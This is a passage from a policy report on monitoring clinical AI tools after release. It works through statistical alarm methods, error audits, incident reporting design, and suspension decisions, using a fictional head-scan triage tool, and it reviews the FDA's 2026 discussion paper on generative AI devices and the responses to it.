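The alarm is reliable only if the usual rate is accurate, and that rate is hard to measure when reports are few. If the average is 6 reports a year, the year used to set the baseline could easily have 2 or 11 by chance. If a maker set m from a year with 2 reports, k would be 0.30 a month. That is below the ordinary average of 0.5, so the sum would reach the alarm level in less than two years even if nothing was wrong. Setting m from a year with 11 reports would raise k to 1.67. Even if the true rate tripled, the average count of 1.5 a month would still be below k, and the alarm might not sound for years.

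The usual rate can also change when nothing is wrong, such as when a hospital becomes a trauma center. Risk-adjusted tests, such as the one in *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* (Matheny, Normand and colleagues, 2011), account for this by basing the expected number on how ill the patients are. Tests that count reports also assume that the reporting rate stays at 6%. If a newspaper story raised it to 18%, the number of reports would triple, just as it would if errors had tripled.

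Reviews of discordant scans avoid that problem, but they can find new errors only on scans where the tool and the radiologist disagree. The delays in the table assume that 80% of harmful errors, old and new, occur on such scans. If the 200 extra errors a year were all bleeds that the radiologists also missed, even a review of every discordant scan would find none of them. The 80% figure is probably the most dangerous assumption, because if it is wrong in this way, the fastest method would give the most convincing false reassurance.

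Smaller increases also take longer to detect. A doubling is only slightly above k, so the same chart of national reports would probably take well over a year to detect it.

### Late diagnoses, new versions and small groups

All these delays hold only if someone knows at once whether an error did harm. If it takes 90 days to establish that a patient is permanently disabled, every delay in the table grows by three months, so a delay of under a month becomes nearly four months. If 40% of patients go to another hospital and nobody learns what happened to them, the audit of 2,000 scans takes more than eight months instead of five.

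Late diagnoses also make recent months look safer than they were. Kulldorff and Silva avoid this by counting events from the date of the prescription and waiting until the risk period is over. But records can change after an analyst has used them, and *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that most sequential methods assume the records will stay the same.

Better record-keeping can also mislead. When the Datalink researchers compared an old whooping cough vaccine with its replacement, the old one seemed to cause fewer seizures, the opposite of what trials had suggested. The health plans had been getting better at recording seizures, so more were recorded for the newer vaccine. A hospital that introduces an AI tool and a better follow-up system in the same year could likewise blame the tool for an increase in recorded errors that came from better follow-up.

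A new version may arrive before the old one has produced enough data. If the maker updated the head-scan tool every three months, a version with the tripled error rate would cause 75 harmful errors in its lifetime but only four or five reports, and the chart needs about ten. Restarting the chart for each version would therefore miss most such faults, while keeping a single chart for all versions would combine data from good and bad versions.

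Frequent updates can also fix a fault before anyone confirms it. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, simulated a sudden change in patients' risk. Continual retraining delayed the median alarm by 80 patients when the change was large, and fewer than half of the simulations with retraining produced an alarm when it was small, often because the model had adapted in time. This is a good outcome if the new version is better, but no findings will include the patients harmed in the meantime.

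Harm to a small group can be hard to see in the total. Suppose children account for 10 of the 100 harmful errors, and the update triples the rate for children only. The total rises from 100 to 120, and national reports rise from 0.5 to 0.6 a month, well below k. A separate chart of reports about children would take more than five years to detect the increase, while a review of all discordant scans from children would take about five months.

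Keeping a separate chart for every group that might be at risk increases the number of false alarms, and 20 charts with the alarm at 4 could produce one every four months. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, note that such charts detect harm faster only if the analyst has chosen roughly the right groups. Age and scanner type are obvious choices for a head-scan tool, but charts for those groups would probably miss a fault confined to patients with an old skull fracture.

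### When a correct alert prevents the outcome

A sepsis tool might flag 100 patients, 50 of whom would develop sepsis without extra treatment. If doctors trust the tool, treat all 100 and prevent 30 cases, the records will show sepsis in only 20 of them. The alerts will then seem to be right 20% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. If the doctors later stopped trusting the tool and no longer acted on its alerts, its measured accuracy would rise to 50%, although the tool had not changed.

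This problem mostly doesn't affect the head-scan tool, because a bleed is visible on the scan whatever the doctors do next. For risk scores, it can make the comparison invalid. A CUSUM of wrong alerts would sound an alarm when doctors began to trust a good tool, and it might stay silent if the tool deteriorated while they were losing trust in it.

Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, and the FDA have proposed several remedies. The simplest, in the 2022 paper by Feng and colleagues, is to follow only the patients who received standard care and check whether the tool's predictions still match their outcomes. This is valid if, among patients with the same score and recorded characteristics, the choice of whom to treat is unrelated to who would have become ill without treatment. It is also valid if doctors act on information that isn't in the records, as long as the resulting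 bias stays constant over time.

Neither condition is easy to check, and the second could fail just when it is needed. A doctor who suspects that the tool has got worse may start to rely more on their own judgment, which changes the bias. In a simulation where this happened at the same time as the fault, the chance of detecting the fault fell by 30%.

The method also runs short of untreated patients if doctors trust the tool too much. In another simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the tool's errors were concentrated among high-risk patients, detection took much longer because hardly any of those patients went untreated.

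A second remedy is to give more weight to untreated patients of the kinds doctors usually treat. If doctors leave 10 of the 100 flagged patients untreated, each of the 10 stands for ten people. Suppose 3 of them develop sepsis. The estimate is then that 30 of the 100 would have developed it without treatment, but with only 10 patients the true figure could be from about 7 to 65. The estimate is also wrong if the doctors left those 10 untreated because they looked well. Feng and colleagues (2023) note that the method requires studying how doctors respond to the tool before monitoring starts, and that it is more likely to fail the more accurate the tool is.

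Randomly assigning patients to treatment or standard care means analysts don't have to guess why doctors treated some patients and not others. But withholding antibiotics from patients who probably have sepsis is unacceptable. Randomization is easier to defend for the tool in the 2023 paper, which predicts whether a patient will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days, because the extra treatment is only a follow-up appointment. Even for that tool, randomization did not always make detection faster.

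The paper compared three measures of accuracy, each with and without randomization, and included an uncorrected chart for comparison. The uncorrected chart was sometimes the fastest and sometimes among the slowest. The best of the three measures checked for overconfidence, meaning predicted risks more extreme than the patients' actual ones. It needs no weights and works nearly as well without randomization. However, it can sound an alarm over a small group for whom the predictions were never accurate, and a hospital committee would find it harder to interpret than the share of alerts that were right. Unless the hospital randomizes, it also assumes that the records contain everything that influenced the doctors' choices.

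These results come from simulations. The 2022 paper also tested its method on real records, using a tool that predicts nausea after surgery. The chart sounded an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic for a fixed version of the tool, while a version that was continually retrained stayed accurate.

### From an alarm to a finding

An alarm should prompt a review of the cases. Nine of the Datalink's ten signals were not safety problems, so it makes sense to check first for mundane explanations, such as duplicate cases, a new diagnosis code or a wrong count of scans. Korean researchers who ran monthly tests on COVID-19 vaccines planned for false alarms and repeated the analysis under different assumptions whenever a signal crossed the threshold, according to *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*.

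In drug safety, experts then discard signals that look unimportant. Suling and Pigeot include very rare drug-event combinations among these, and they warn that this step can discard signals of real harm. Discarding a signal because it is rare would be a mistake in clinical AI, because the purpose of the surveillance is to find rare errors.

If the errors are real, the maker can look for their cause by running the old and new versions on the ten or so scans that triggered the alarm. If the old version finds six or seven of the bleeds, the update caused those misses, and the tool would have missed the other three or four even without the update.

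If both versions miss all ten, the cause is probably elsewhere. Venugopal and colleagues recommend a root cause analysis that separates faults in the algorithm from faults in the images it receives or its connection to other systems. For instance, if the tool flags a bleed when rerun, the original alert may never have reached the radiologist's queue. In their example of a scanner whose software had changed, the analysis led to a limited rollback a week after the alarm.

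Reviewers still have to decide whether the miss injured the patient. For event (a), the queue's records and a neurologist's opinion would help settle that. Two reviewers should judge it separately, without knowing which version analyzed the scan, because they may be tempted to blame a version they already suspect.

Case review can't show whether patients would be better off without the tool, because a chart compares the tool only with its own past. Suppose that in these 200 hospitals late readings would injure 250 patients a year with no triage software, 150 with the old version and 350 with the new one. The old version contributes to 100 of its 150 injuries, but overall it spares 100 patients a year. The right response to the alarm would be to go back to the old version, since switching off the software would lead to 100 more injuries a year than the old version would.

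A list of the tool's errors can't provide those totals, because it leaves out the patients the tool helped. Researchers need a comparison group, such as similar hospitals that don't use the tool or the same hospitals before they installed it. The first comparison can mislead if the hospitals differ in other ways, and the second if care has changed since. A randomized comparison would be more convincing. Feng and colleagues (2023) point out that measuring a tool's effect on patients requires a different kind of randomization from measuring its accuracy, because the hospital has to vary whether staff see the tool's output at all.

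Comparing two versions is much easier. The maker could install each update at 100 hospitals chosen at random and wait two months before giving it to the other 100. If all discordant scans were reviewed, the hospitals with the bad update would find about 20 harmful errors in that time and the others about 7. If the two versions were equally safe, a gap that large in the same direction would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. Half of the hospitals would also never have received the faulty version.

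## How should the parts be combined into one surveillance system?

No method in use finds every harmful error, and most methods need data that another one supplies. An audit needs a log of what the tool did, an alarm needs counts from many hospitals, and a decision to withdraw an update needs the cases behind the alarm. A combined system could work in this order:

1. The software logs every use, with its version, the input, the output and what the user did.
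2. Anyone who sees a wrong output can report it in seconds from the screen they are working on.
3. Hospitals audit discordant cases.
4. An outside body pools the counts from all hospitals.
5. Reviewers investigate alarms.
6. Someone with the authority to act corrects or suspends the tool, and the people who reported the problem hear what happened.

Hospitals and registries already do most of these things separately, but nobody seems to run the whole sequence for clinical AI.

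### Logging and reporting

The log provides the denominator by recording how many scans went through each version of the tool. If a product runs on another company's language model, the log must also identify the version of that model, because that company may update it. The FDA has asked how device makers could detect such updates, for example through contracts or technical controls, according to the law firm Covington's alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

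The log has to record the user's actions because a radiologist who saw the tool's result before reading the scan may have copied its mistake. It also has to be kept longer than the AI Act's minimum of six months, because some injuries come to light a year later.

The pharmacy system needs a button, in addition to the one on the tool's own screen, because the pharmacist who caught the tenfold dose in test event (c) was looking at a prescription and may never have seen the assistant's answer. The prescription also needs a tag that identifies the assistant. In (b), the clinic note needs a similar tag so that whoever treats the allergic reaction can see that a scribe drafted it.

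The software can fill in most of the report:

| Field | Who fills it in | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Number of the log entry | Software | Merges several reports of one event |
| Product, version, underlying model and settings | Software | Reveals a fault confined to one update |
| Input and output | Software | Lets the maker rerun the case |
| What the user saw and did | Software | Separates a missed finding from an ignored alert |
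| Kind of error, from a short shared list | Reporter | Lets analysts count like with like |
| Effect on the patient, including "not yet known" | Reporter, then reviewer | Separates near misses from harm |
| Correct answer, and the evidence for it | Reviewer | Separates errors from differences of opinion |
| Dates of use, injury and report | Software and reviewer | Exposes late reports and backlogs |
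| Age group, scanner and hospital | Software | Reveals faults that affect only some patients |
| Other AI tools used in the patient's care | Software | The error may have started in another tool |
| What prompted the report | Reporter, optional | Helps identify reports that followed publicity |

The reporter has to fill in only the kind of error and the effect on the patient, and "unsure" should be an acceptable answer to both. A long form would deter many of the clinicians who already say they have no time to report. One report should reach the hospital, the maker and the pooling body under the same number. The maker can then decide whether the law also requires a formal report.

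Some clinicians don't report errors because they believe one case adds nothing, so telling people what came of their reports, as ECRI already does, is cheap and probably worthwhile.

### Which errors would get through?

The fictional head-scan tool makes 100 harmful errors a year. Suppose the report button raises the reporting rate from 6% to 23%, roughly what training might achieve temporarily. Suppose hospitals also review all 2,700 bleeds that the radiologist reported but the tool missed, and reread the first scans of the 2,000 patients who return with a bleed within 30 days.

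| Layer | Harmful errors found per year | What it overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 23 | Errors that nobody notices or has time to report |
| Review of bleeds the tool missed | 80 | Bleeds that the radiologist also missed |
| Rereading after a return visit | 15 | Patients who die at home or go to another hospital |
| All three | 95 | |

The review of missed bleeds would also find most of the 23 reported errors, so reports add little to the total. But reports are faster, and they can describe problems that no audit checks for, such as an alert that went to the wrong queue.

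The total of 95 is based on the assumption that reviewers learn what happened to every patient. If 40% of patients go elsewhere for later care and nobody shares their records, reviewers would find 57 harmful errors in the two audits instead of 95. Linking records between hospitals would therefore improve surveillance of this tool more than perfecting the report form would.

Even with complete records, five errors go undetected by every layer because the tool and the radiologist both missed the bleed and the patient did not return within 30 days. The system would also miss most harm to patients whose scans the tool read correctly, such as a patient whose urgent scan was delayed by false alarms on other patients' scans. The log would record the delay but not whether it harmed the patient.

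The other test events are harder to detect. Comparing the note with the recording would reveal the missing allergy in (b), but only if the clinic kept the recording and something prompted the review. The near miss in (c) goes unrecorded if the pharmacist corrects the dose without pressing the button. If a doctor asks a general chatbot on a personal phone, there is no log, tag or button.

### Who can suspend a tool, and on what evidence?

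Marcus Schabacker, ECRI's chief executive, wants hospitals to settle this before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management separates three decisions: overriding the tool immediately, suspending it across a unit, and bringing it back into use. Drills can test whether staff know who makes each decision.

A clinician should be able to override the tool for one patient based on their own judgment alone. A named person on call should be able to suspend it across the hospital when a fault could affect many patients, for example if alerts stop arriving. The maker can withdraw a version everywhere. The FDA can order the maker to tell users to stop using a device, but only if it finds a reasonable probability of serious harm or death.

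How much evidence they need depends on what they would do instead of keeping the update. In the earlier example, late readings injure 250 patients a year without triage software, 150 with the old version and 350 with a faulty update. Going back to the old version prevents 200 injuries a year if the fault is real and does very little harm if it isn't, so a few misses that only the new version makes should be enough evidence to do it. Switching the software off prevents 100 injuries a year if the fault is real but causes 100 if it isn't, so it is worth doing only if the fault is more likely than not.

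One harmful error is weak evidence by itself, since a tool working as usual would produce one every two years at each hospital. A hospital can return to the old version only if the maker keeps it available, which is worth requiring in the contract. Before a suspended tool returns to use, someone other than its main users should check that it passes the stored test cases, including the scans that led to the suspension.

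### What is already under way?

The largest American project is the FDA contract that ECRI announced on December 3, 2026. Yesil (2026) reports in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that ECRI will form a Clinical AI Advisory Group of US hospitals and analyze 12 months of data on AI devices in use. It will publish independent evaluation reports and interactive dashboards. 康 (2026) reports in *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* that ECRI will also test selected devices in its own laboratory.

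Recruitment of hospitals runs until March 2027. If the 12 months start then, the full results can't arrive before spring 2028.

Schabacker gave no contract value or hospital names when describing the project in November. The number of hospitals will largely determine what the project can detect. Suppose 20 hospitals joined, and all of them used the fictional tool and reviewed every discordant scan. They would find about eight harmful errors in a normal year and take about five months to detect a tripling of that rate. If only four of the 20 used the tool, detection would take about two years, which is longer than the project will collect data. The project could still measure ordinary accuracy well, because even four hospitals would together have more than 1,000 bleeds a year.

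The FDA has tried to pool device data before. In 2016 it funded the consortium that set up NESTcc, a coordinating center that later chose the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton as a partner for an active medical device surveillance program. Radiologists have a professional standard, the first practice parameter for imaging AI, which the American College of Radiology's council approved at its 2026 annual meeting, according to The Cancer Letter's *American College of Radiology approves first ever Practice Parameter* (2026). The standard calls for an inventory of AI tools, local testing before use and monitoring afterwards, as summarized in Awesome Capital's *American College of Radiology issues AI practice parameters* (2026).

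Europe seems to have no equivalent of the ECRI project. EUDAMED's unfinished vigilance module will pool incident reports, but not hospitals' audit results. According to Yesil, draft UK guidance would limit five AI tools for prostate cancer imaging to a two-year trial period instead of full adoption.

### Who should report, who should monitor and who should pay?

The best argument for mandatory reporting is that it's fairer to careful makers. If only they report, their products look the most dangerous, and their reports can mask signs of a problem in a competitor's product. The best argument for voluntary reporting is that people describe near misses more freely when they don't fear legal consequences. Requiring reports also doesn't guarantee them. Hospitals sent only 5 of the 15 reports that Medicare or state rules required.

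The existing rules on feedback, complaints and improvement include no method for measuring accuracy in use. Device makers say they have enough duties already, and their trade association points to these rules in RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. A reasonable compromise would be to require automatic counts of uses and disagreements, which don't depend on anyone deciding to report them, and to leave clinicians' accounts voluntary.

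Public data would let hospitals avoid weak products and let outsiders check a maker's claims. But a hospital that audits carefully will find more errors and may appear worse than one that doesn't audit, and publication could expose patients' private information or makers' trade secrets. The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, proposes periodic retesting in which hospitals never see the maker's code and makers never see patient data. The same separation could work for routine surveillance. The body that pools the data could publish error rates for each version of a product, with a note on how hospitals looked for errors, and keep individual cases confidential.

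People also disagree about who should do the monitoring. The maker can compare versions and fix faults, but it has an interest in finding few, and it usually can't see what happened to patients. Hospitals can see patient outcomes, and they know their own patients. At an FDA advisory meeting reported by RAPS, Peter Elkin of the University at Buffalo said local governance was probably more important than national governance because "value sets are often local". But one hospital has too few harmful errors to detect a change in their rate. An independent body can pool data from all hospitals, but only if they share it. The FDA is unlikely to do this alone. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman, 2025) notes that the agency has acknowledged it lacks the resources to expand its own monitoring much.

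Given these strengths, hospitals should audit, an independent body should pool the results and raise alarms, and the maker should investigate the cause. The regulator should step in if the maker does not act.

Hospitals can argue that the maker profits from the tool and so should pay to show that it works. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) was one of many responses to an FDA request for comment on measuring performance in use. 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight* reports that the association has drawn attention to barriers at rural and safety-net hospitals. Makers can reply that surveillance costs fall hardest on small companies. ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* links the growing burden to the market's concentration in fewer firms.

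A fee per use would partly answer both complaints. At the earlier price of $33 a review, checking all 20,000 of the fictional tool's discordant scans would cost about $670,000 a year, or 67 cents for each scan the tool reads. Checking only the 2,700 missed bleeds would cost 9 cents a scan. A small maker would pay in proportion to its sales, and a rural hospital would be paid for its reviewers' time. Following up patients and building the system would cost extra.

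### The FDA's discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA's device center published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, with 26 questions open for comment until October 19. The FDA's introductory page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes the paper as neither guidance nor a policy proposal. The paper leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority for the ideas in it. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year, but Covington warns that formal policy could take years.

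The paper would judge risk by how much the software does and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The software can inform, direct the user toward an action, act under a professional's supervision, or act alone. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives an example in which software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would rank below software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The dosing assistant in (c) would probably count as directing an action, with severe consequences if it is wrong. The scribe in (b) might fall outside both scales, because the paper does not say which functions are devices.

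Testing before release would resemble the way physicians qualify. Benchmark tests would serve as board exams, and "clinical confirmation" would serve as supervised practice. Clinical confirmation could mean running the software on past cases, running it with its output hidden from staff, or conducting a full trial. Makers would test the finished product, not just the language model inside it. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA's reason for a new approach, which is that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large" for traditional testing "to be practical".

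Independent organizations might run some of the tests or maintain the test data, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Language model developers could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information that device makers could cite. The paper also raises the question of whether AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps on their own, need extra oversight.

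The paper suggests three kinds of monitoring after release: repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs, and watching for drift. A predetermined change control plan could cover updates.

The most important question is whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about benefits and risks in return for more reliance on monitoring. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* calls this the FDA paper's most consequential idea; its author, a consultant, had asked an FDA advisory committee for this trade. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that earlier FDA guidance already allowed later data to settle some questions about effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice. Lenz adds that the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers.

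The FDA's recent decisions differ on whether a device can be released without premarket review. In April 2026 it refused to exempt radiology AI from that review, citing the limits of monitoring after release, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. But its TEMPO pilot lets companies collect data from real use while exempt from premarket authorization, MedTech Dive reports. One participant provides cognitive behavioral therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

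### How people responded

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but wants clear criteria and worked examples. It fears that a small difference in how the FDA classifies a product could lead to very different requirements, and that makers would design products to fit a classification rather than to reduce risk. It also wants the FDA to consider harm from sending patients to care they don't need, as well as from failing to send them to care they need.

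ATA Action, which lobbies for telemedicine, argues that the FDA should compare a device with the care patients would realistically get without it. In rural areas, that may be a six-month wait or no care (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). This is a strong argument for accepting some uncertainty, because a tool with known faults can still be better than nothing. But injuries to patients who rarely see a doctor are the least likely to be recorded, so monitoring would protect these patients least.

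Vaidya reports that the provider groups that want makers held responsible argue that makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are looser than they should be. Owens thinks vendors are responsible for keeping their products working well, but says "that's not always happening". Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. In an earlier submission on AI devices, the National Health Council, which represents patient organizations, also called for surveillance after release.

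### Would monitoring make up for less testing?

Relying on surveillance instead of a pre-release study is a bad trade when errors are common. Suppose a maker skips a 1,500-scan study and releases a head-scan tool that makes a harmful error in 1 of every 500 scans. The study would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one such error, and would have put about three patients at risk. In national use, the tool would injure five or six patients a day. A chart of error reports with a baseline of 1 harmful error in 10,000 scans would signal a problem after about two weeks, even if only 6% of the errors were reported, but by then the tool would have injured about 70 people.

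The trade gives up much less for rare errors, because the study would probably have missed them anyway. If the true rate is 3 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, a study of 1,500 scans has a 64% chance of finding no harmful error. Lunde found outcome results for only three of 1,357 devices, so the FDA often has little certainty about patient harm in the first place.

The benefit to patients depends on the monitoring. With national reports alone, detecting that tripled rate takes about seven months, and 110 extra patients are injured in that time. Reviewing every discordant scan cuts the delay to under a month and the extra injuries to about 8 patients, if reviewers know at once who suffered harm. If they need 90 days to find out, nearly 60 extra patients are injured.

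A limited release would reduce the number of patients injured during that delay. At 20 hospitals instead of 200, the same review would take five months to collect enough errors, and about 8 extra patients would be injured in that time, the same number as in national use. But only 5 more would be injured during the 90 days of follow-up, compared with 50 nationally. The total would be about 13 instead of nearly 60.

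The paper's three kinds of monitoring would not achieve this. A repeated benchmark is unlikely to contain the rare case that causes harm, and a few hundred extra errors in a million scans would barely change a drift monitor's readings. Even if the rate of harmful errors tripled, a random sample of 2,000 scans would have a 55% chance of containing none. A serious version of the trade would also need reviews of discordant cases and patient follow-up.

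Errors in generative AI are harder to find through monitoring. A radiologist reads every head scan, so the tool's output can be compared with that reading, but usually nobody writes a second version of an AI scribe's note. The FDA is considering accepting less testing before release in exchange for more monitoring afterward for generative AI products, whose errors monitoring is least able to find. Less testing would also weaken the monitoring, because an alarm needs an expected error rate, which for a new product has to come from testing.

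The trade could still be reasonable under strict conditions. The maker would first have to run a study large enough to rule out common harmful errors. The FDA would approve the audit method and the alarm level before release, and limit the number of hospitals using the tool until the first results were in. Authorization would expire on a fixed date, as the British draft guidance limits the prostate tools to two years. If the maker never collected the data, the tool would go out of use without anyone having to prove that it had injured a patient.
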